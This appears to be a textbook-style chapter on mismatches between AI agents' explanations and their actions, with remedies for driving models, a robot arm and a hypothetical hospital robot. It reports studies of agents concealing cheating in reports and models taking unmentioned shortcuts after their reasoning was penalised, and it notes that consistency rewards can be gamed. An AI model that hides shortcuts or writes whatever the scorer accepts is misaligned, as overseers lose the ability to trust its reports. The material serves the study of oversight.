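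A tester can check for trained self-presentation by asking a question that has no flattering answer. Instead of asking the hospital robot whether it puts urgent items first, the tester can ask whether it more often passes by an urgent item to save time or leaves routine deliveries until they are hours late. The tester can then check the answer against the robot's log.

Self-reports and conduct may also differ because the model is responding to different text in each case. Kang and colleagues asked the agent for a commitment before it had seen a deadline or an angry manager. Even two self-reports can disagree when the format changes. Contreras asked about the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios. The two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models (a correlation of −0.07), so at least one ranking must be a poor guide to conduct.

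A tester can check whether a change of context explains a mismatch between an agent's self-report and its action by copying the run just before the agent acts, asking the question in the copy and letting the original continue. If the copy's answer predicts the action but the answer at the start of the task did not, the change of context is probably the cause. If the copy's answer is also wrong, the cause is more likely to be something else, although the question changes the context slightly. Asking the question only in the copy also prevents it from influencing the action.

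A report counts as concealment only if the model had the accurate information and withheld it for its effect on the listener, the same standard that applies to the robot's false reason for its long route. GPT-4.1's denials meet this standard, but the researchers had instructed it to keep the secret. The reports that omitted a faulty test are harder to interpret, because some of the agents that cheated may not have noticed the conflict. In Lumen-bench and the AISI investigation, the models openly stated the objection to their own conduct.

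If agents tailor their reports to their audience, the reports should change when the agents expect someone to check. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated, and told some of them to expect an auditor. Of those agents, 31.0% reported the cheating, compared with 29.0% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reporting varied far more by model. Two Claude models reported the peer in 86.7% to 96.7% of cases, and the other models in 0% to 20%. The similar rates with and without an expected auditor are some evidence against tailoring, but an agent has less reason to hide a peer's cheating than its own. A direct test would vary whether agents expect an audit on tasks where they can cheat themselves, and compare their reports with the logs.

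## Correcting an inconsistent agent or explainer

A tester can show that the hospital robot goes to the nearest item while its explainer outputs "I deliver urgent items first", but the tests can't settle which of the two is wrong. That depends on what the hospital wants. If porters carry everything urgent by hand and the robot only clears the backlog, engineers should correct the explanation. They should correct the behaviour instead if nurses use the robot for blood samples.

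The engineers could correct the explanation by changing it to "I go to the nearest waiting item". They should test the new explanation as strictly as the old one, and tell the nurses, who may have relied on the old one, that it has changed.

To correct the behaviour, the engineers could retrain the robot with a penalty for every minute an item waits. Suppose delivering a sample takes 6 minutes and delivering a letter takes 2, including the drive back. The penalty per minute is 1 point for the letter and w points for the sample.

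| Order | Letter arrives after | Sample arrives after | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter first | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 + 8w |
| Sample first | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 + 6w |

Taking the sample first gives the lower penalty only if w is greater than 3. With w = 1, a well-trained robot would take the letter first, as it does now. In general, w has to exceed the sample's delivery time divided by the letter's. If the engineers choose w = 5, the robot should still deliver the letter first when the sample would take more than five times as long. They would then need to correct the explanation as well, for example to "I deliver urgent items first unless they are much farther away".

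In published systems, either the stated decision or the behaviour can be at fault. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) examined MindDrive, a driving model that outputs a speed decision and a planned trajectory. The two conflicted on 66.4% of recorded frames. Judged against what an expert driver did next, only the stated decision was wrong in 71% of the conflicts, and only the trajectory was wrong in 13%. Changing the trajectory to match the stated decision would therefore usually have made the driving worse. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm whose written plans were correct on all the familiar tasks in one test. Most failures came from its movements, so it makes sense to correct the movements in that case.

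The four remedies below differ in what they change and in what happens if the stated goal or decision is itself wrong.

| Remedy | What engineers change | Main cost | If the statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select actions at run time | Nothing in the trained agent; extra software chooses among its proposals | Computation before acting, and a way to predict outcomes | The software selects actions that carry out the wrong plan |
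| Reward agreement in training | The model's weights, which affect both text and actions | A training run and a reliable judge | Training can produce agreement by changing either side |
| Make the stated decision binding | The planner and its training data | Examples of several decisions for each scene | The agent carries out the mistake |
| Rebuild the explanation module | Only the explanation | Access to the agent's internal state | The explanation improves and the behaviour stays the same |

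### Selecting actions at run time

A model that samples its movements at random may produce some that fit its plan and some that don't. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. Their method simulates several attempts before the arm moves.

After the model writes the next step of its plan, it generates ten candidate sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts the outcome of each. GPT-4o is given the written step and images from before and after the movements, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the step. The arm carries out the first sequence that passes, and the model does not need to be retrained.

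The table gives success rates for a model trained on the largest of three datasets.

| Tasks | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Extra or different objects nearby | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 38% | 53% |

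Selection can only help if at least one candidate is good. If one candidate in five carries out the plan and the candidates are independent, a set of ten will include a good one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one in a hundred does, a set of ten will include a good one about 10% of the time. A shortage of good candidates probably explains why selection didn't help on new combinations when the model had trained on the smallest dataset (18% without selection and 16% with it).

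Going from one candidate to ten raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. That average includes some long waits, because each query to GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds. The queries ran in the background while the model continued with other candidates, but a robot working among people might still have to pause between steps.

The need for a simulator is a bigger drawback. In these tests, the candidates ran in copies of the test environment, and the system then continued from the final state of the successful copy, so the predictions were perfect. A real arm would need a detailed digital copy of its surroundings or a learned model of them, and errors in either would reduce the gains.

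The hospital robot's engineers would have an easier job because they would need only a map to check which proposed route leads to a tagged item. But if the policy always proposes the nearest item, they would have no better route to select.

### Rewarding agreement in training

Run-time selection doesn't change the model itself. Engineers can try to make the model more consistent by rewarding agreement between its reasoning and its actions during reinforcement learning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes such a reward for NVIDIA's driving model. Software converts the planned trajectory into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the reasoning. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that the software can't interpret also gets 0, so the model can't earn the reward by writing vaguely.

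When the text calls for slowing down but the trajectory speeds up, the model can earn the consistency reward equally well by braking or by writing that it will speed up. If the hospital robot were rewarded only for agreement, it might still leave the urgent samples behind, as long as its explanation said so. *Alpamayo-R1* therefore combines the consistency reward with two others. One scores the text from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation, and the other scores the trajectory on collisions, jerkiness and how closely it matches an expert's driving.

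This training works on trajectories that the language model writes as tokens, but a separate action network produces the trajectory the car follows. Any agreement learned in the tokens has to carry over to that network to affect how the car drives.

The first downloadable version of the model was not trained with this reward. NVIDIA published the weights in December 2025 as Alpamayo-R1 and later renamed them Alpamayo 1. The official description, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), cites the paper but doesn't mention reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a user, dedarrow, pointed out that the code's FAQ describes the release as having had supervised training only. In simulation, the user had seen the model generate a plan to nudge left past a parked car while its trajectory curved right, causing collisions. The same post cites the paper as crediting reinforcement learning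 with a 37% improvement in consistency.

Alpamayo 1.5 did go through reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), which doesn't state whether the consistency reward was included. It also has a different base model from its predecessor. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds more strongly than its predecessor to changes in its text, but nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the consistency reward.

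Foutter and colleagues checked whether reinforcement learning that improves an Alpamayo model's driving also improves its reasoning. An annotator compared the model's reasoning before and after training on 200 scenes, judging whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Lateral accuracy improved most reliably where the new reasoning was better, but trajectories also improved in scenes where the reasoning was no better and in some where it was worse. The 200 scenes were split into many groups, so the result for any one group is uncertain. Even so, the study gives little reason to expect that rewarding better driving will also improve explanations.

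So they trained a critic, Pinocchio, to reward the reasoning directly. For each output, it estimates the probability that each of the five pairs in their consistency check agrees, from the scene and its description to the justification and the trajectory. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the model then receives

reward = −(trajectory error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

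Here c₁ to c₅ are the five probabilities. If all are 0.9, their logarithms add up to −0.53. If one falls to 0.1, they add up to −2.72, so a single clear contradiction lowers the score sharply. The individual terms also show which link failed, which a single score of 0 or 1 does not.

Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the critic's training examples. On 100 outputs that four people also labelled, it agreed with the majority in 87–95% of cases, depending on the pair. The trained critic's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs, was 87%.

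The researchers trained several versions of a planner on American driving, each with a different reward, and tested them on about 20,000 German scenes.

| Reward in training | Trajectory error | All five pairs consistent | Description fits scene | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Accurate trajectory | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
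| Reasoning that predicts the action | 5.55 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Reasoning tested by swapping it during training | 4.20 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning like the expert's, scored by a judge model | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Accurate trajectory and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Compared with rewarding the trajectory alone, Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points but also increased trajectory error by just under 4% (3% on American scenes). That seems a reasonable trade-off if people will act on the explanations. Pinocchio's advantage over the judge model's reward is much smaller, about 4 points, and the judge model's reward did better at making descriptions fit the scene. Pinocchio was also least accurate on the two pairs that involve the description, so its weaknesses seem to have carried over to the planner.

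The swapping reward hardly changed consistency, but it may still have worked, because it is meant to make the reasoning influence the action and the table reports only whether the two agree. For the same reason, Pinocchio's higher score doesn't show that the planner uses its text, since passing all five checks is necessary for that but not sufficient.

Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged these results, so the planner may have learned partly to produce what Gemini accepts. The comparison with human labels came before the training, so it can't rule this out. On the 66 scenes with added hazards, the planner trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded to it consistently in five (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the planner trained on trajectories alone.

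### Making the stated decision binding

A reward encourages a planner to agree with the stated decision, but the planner can still learn to ignore that decision and plan from the scene alone. Zhang and colleagues show why ordinary driving data doesn't prevent this. Each recorded scene has one expert trajectory, and therefore one correct decision, so a planner that works only from the scene could get exactly the same training score as any planner that uses the stated decision.

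Their model, Commit2Drive, states one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as "stop within 16 m". For each scene, it learns from several decisions, each paired with a trajectory. Most of these trajectories are artificial and keep the expert's path but change the speed along it. For a car travelling at 8 m/s, the artificial trajectories end three seconds later at 0, 5.6, 8 and 9.5 m/s. The expert's own trajectory replaces the artificial one for the decision the expert made. Software removes trajectories that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule, which leaves an average of 2.7 decisions per scene. A planner that ignored the stated decision could match only one of a scene's trajectories.

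A fixed rule labels each trajectory with a decision: "stop" if the final speed is below 0.5 m/s, "slow down" or "accelerate" if the speed falls or rises by more than 1 m/s, and "keep speed" otherwise. Training penalises the planner when this label differs from the decision the planner received.

On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from its planned trajectory on 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive. When the researchers replaced the decision with another one, Commit2Drive's trajectory followed the new decision at least 99% of the time, and MindDrive's 27–30% of the time. This is stronger evidence than agreement alone that Commit2Drive's trajectory depends on its decision. Without the extra decisions, the trajectory followed every decision it was given on only 32.4% of frames.

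This did not visibly reduce driving quality. Commit2Drive completed 55.9% of 220 test routes successfully, while MindDrive managed 46.6% on the same computer, although its developers had reported 55.1%. The main drawback is that creating the alternatives requires recordings of where every nearby vehicle and pedestrian went. The method also covers only speed, so a car could still say it will nudge left but then nudge right.

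A planner that follows its stated decision will do so even when the decision is wrong. The table shows the share of planned trajectories that would hit something within three seconds, first when the planner is given correct decisions and then when it is given decisions predicted by an earlier version of the model.

| Planner's training | Correct decisions | Predicted decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Several decisions per scene | 0.50% | 1.31% |
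| Only the expert's decision | 1.08% | 1.16% |

The planner that follows its decisions was safer when they were correct, but its collision rate rose from 0.50% to 1.31% with predicted ones. The other planner's rate hardly changed, presumably because it often ignored the decision. The difference between 1.31% and 1.16% may be due to chance, since the second row comes from a single training run. The increase from 0.50% is a clearer warning that an agent that follows its decisions will also follow wrong ones. For example, if a clerk tags the wrong item, a hospital robot bound to its stated goal will reliably fetch that item.

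Commit2Drive has some protection against this. If its cameras detect a red light for its lane, it can't choose to keep its speed or accelerate. Engineers can also let a rule, such as one that requires a stop before a likely collision, replace the stated decision. In one test, the trajectory followed 7,372 of 7,375 decisions made by such rules. However, the overall driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6. Neither protection helps when the cameras miss the hazard.

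The binding also lasts for only one plan. The car replans at every step, so a later decision can replace the one a passenger has just read. Over the following 2.5 seconds, the car's motion still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames, though this was better than MindDrive's 80.2% on the same routes.

### Rebuilding the explanation on the agent's state

If the behaviour is acceptable, the simplest fix is usually to leave the policy alone and have the explanation module base its explanation on what the agent is doing. MindDrive's stated decision matched the expert's on 33% of frames, and its trajectory matched on 71%. If its module had used Zhang and colleagues' rule to derive the stated decision from the planned trajectory, the two would have agreed on every frame, and the stated decision would have matched the expert's on 71% of frames.

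Reporting a self-driving car's plan after the model has made it guarantees that the explanation agrees with the plan. It tells passengers accurately what the car is about to do, but not why.

To give reasons, the module needs the facts that were available to action selection. Zhang and colleagues asked the language part of another driving model, ORION, about things its perception system had also reported. The two disagreed about hazards in 12.9% of the scored frames, and the language part was wrong in 84% of the disagreements the researchers could check. Building the sentences directly from the perception system's output would have avoided most of these errors. It would have made almost no difference for red lights, where both were correct about 96% of the time. Even an accurate sentence about a hazard can mislead if the planner never took that hazard into account.

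For the hospital robot, the rebuilt module should receive the same tags and distances as the policy, the commands that reach the wheels, and the name of the component that issued each command. It could then output "Going to the charger because the battery is low" when the motion controller has taken over. It should mention urgency only if the software that chose the item checked the tag. If a neural network made the choice, the module can report the pattern testers have measured, such as "I usually go to the nearest item". Sometimes the available terms will be too crude, as they were for the pole-balancing agents, and engineers will have to add new ones.

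This remedy probably takes the least work of the four, and it can't make the robot's deliveries worse. It may make the explanations less popular, though. A nurse will probably like "I usually go to the nearest item" less than the old explanation, but it lets the nurse decide to carry the blood sample by hand.

### When training hides the mismatch

Training an explanation to look better can hide a problem without fixing it. Google described an accidental example in its October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google used this case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

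Anyone who counted only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have thought the training had succeeded. The same could happen with the hospital robot. Suppose it passes over 20 urgent items a week and its module mentions 18 of them. After engineers penalise these mentions, the robot still passes over 20 items, but the module mentions only 7. Mentions have fallen by 61%, while the number of urgent items passed over without mention has risen from 2 to 13.

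Rewarding agreement is less risky than penalising admissions, because an honest account of bad behaviour can still score well. OpenAI's confession training also protects honest accounts, by scoring the confession separately from the answer. But any reward that depends on the text gives the model a reason to write whatever the scorer accepts. It might learn to choose safe wording, or to leave out the part of its reasoning that would expose a contradiction.

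Improvement on a measure that engineers used in training is weak evidence that the repair worked. Commit2Drive learned to satisfy the same rule that the researchers used to count its mismatches. By that rule, its mismatch rate was 78 percentage points lower than MindDrive's. When measured on the car's actual motion, which the training didn't target, the rate was 28 points lower. Both are real improvements, but the second is a better indication of what a passenger would see.

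Engineers should therefore keep some tests out of training altogether:

- **A count of what the agent did**, taken from its actions without reading its explanations. For the robot, this is the number of urgent items it passed over.
- **Labels from people** on explanations produced after the repair. A second judge model is useful too, provided it neither scored the training nor labelled data for the critic.
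- **At least one kind of intervention.** If training rewarded the agent for responding to swapped decisions, testers can remove objects from the scene instead.
- **Situations in which the stated goal and its rivals lead to different actions**, in buildings or on roads that the training didn't include.
- **Runs in which nobody asks for an explanation**, to check that the behaviour improved there as well.

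Even these tests become less reliable if engineers keep using them to choose between repairs. If they try ten repairs that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It is better to compare repairs on one set of trips and save another set to test the version that the hospital will use.
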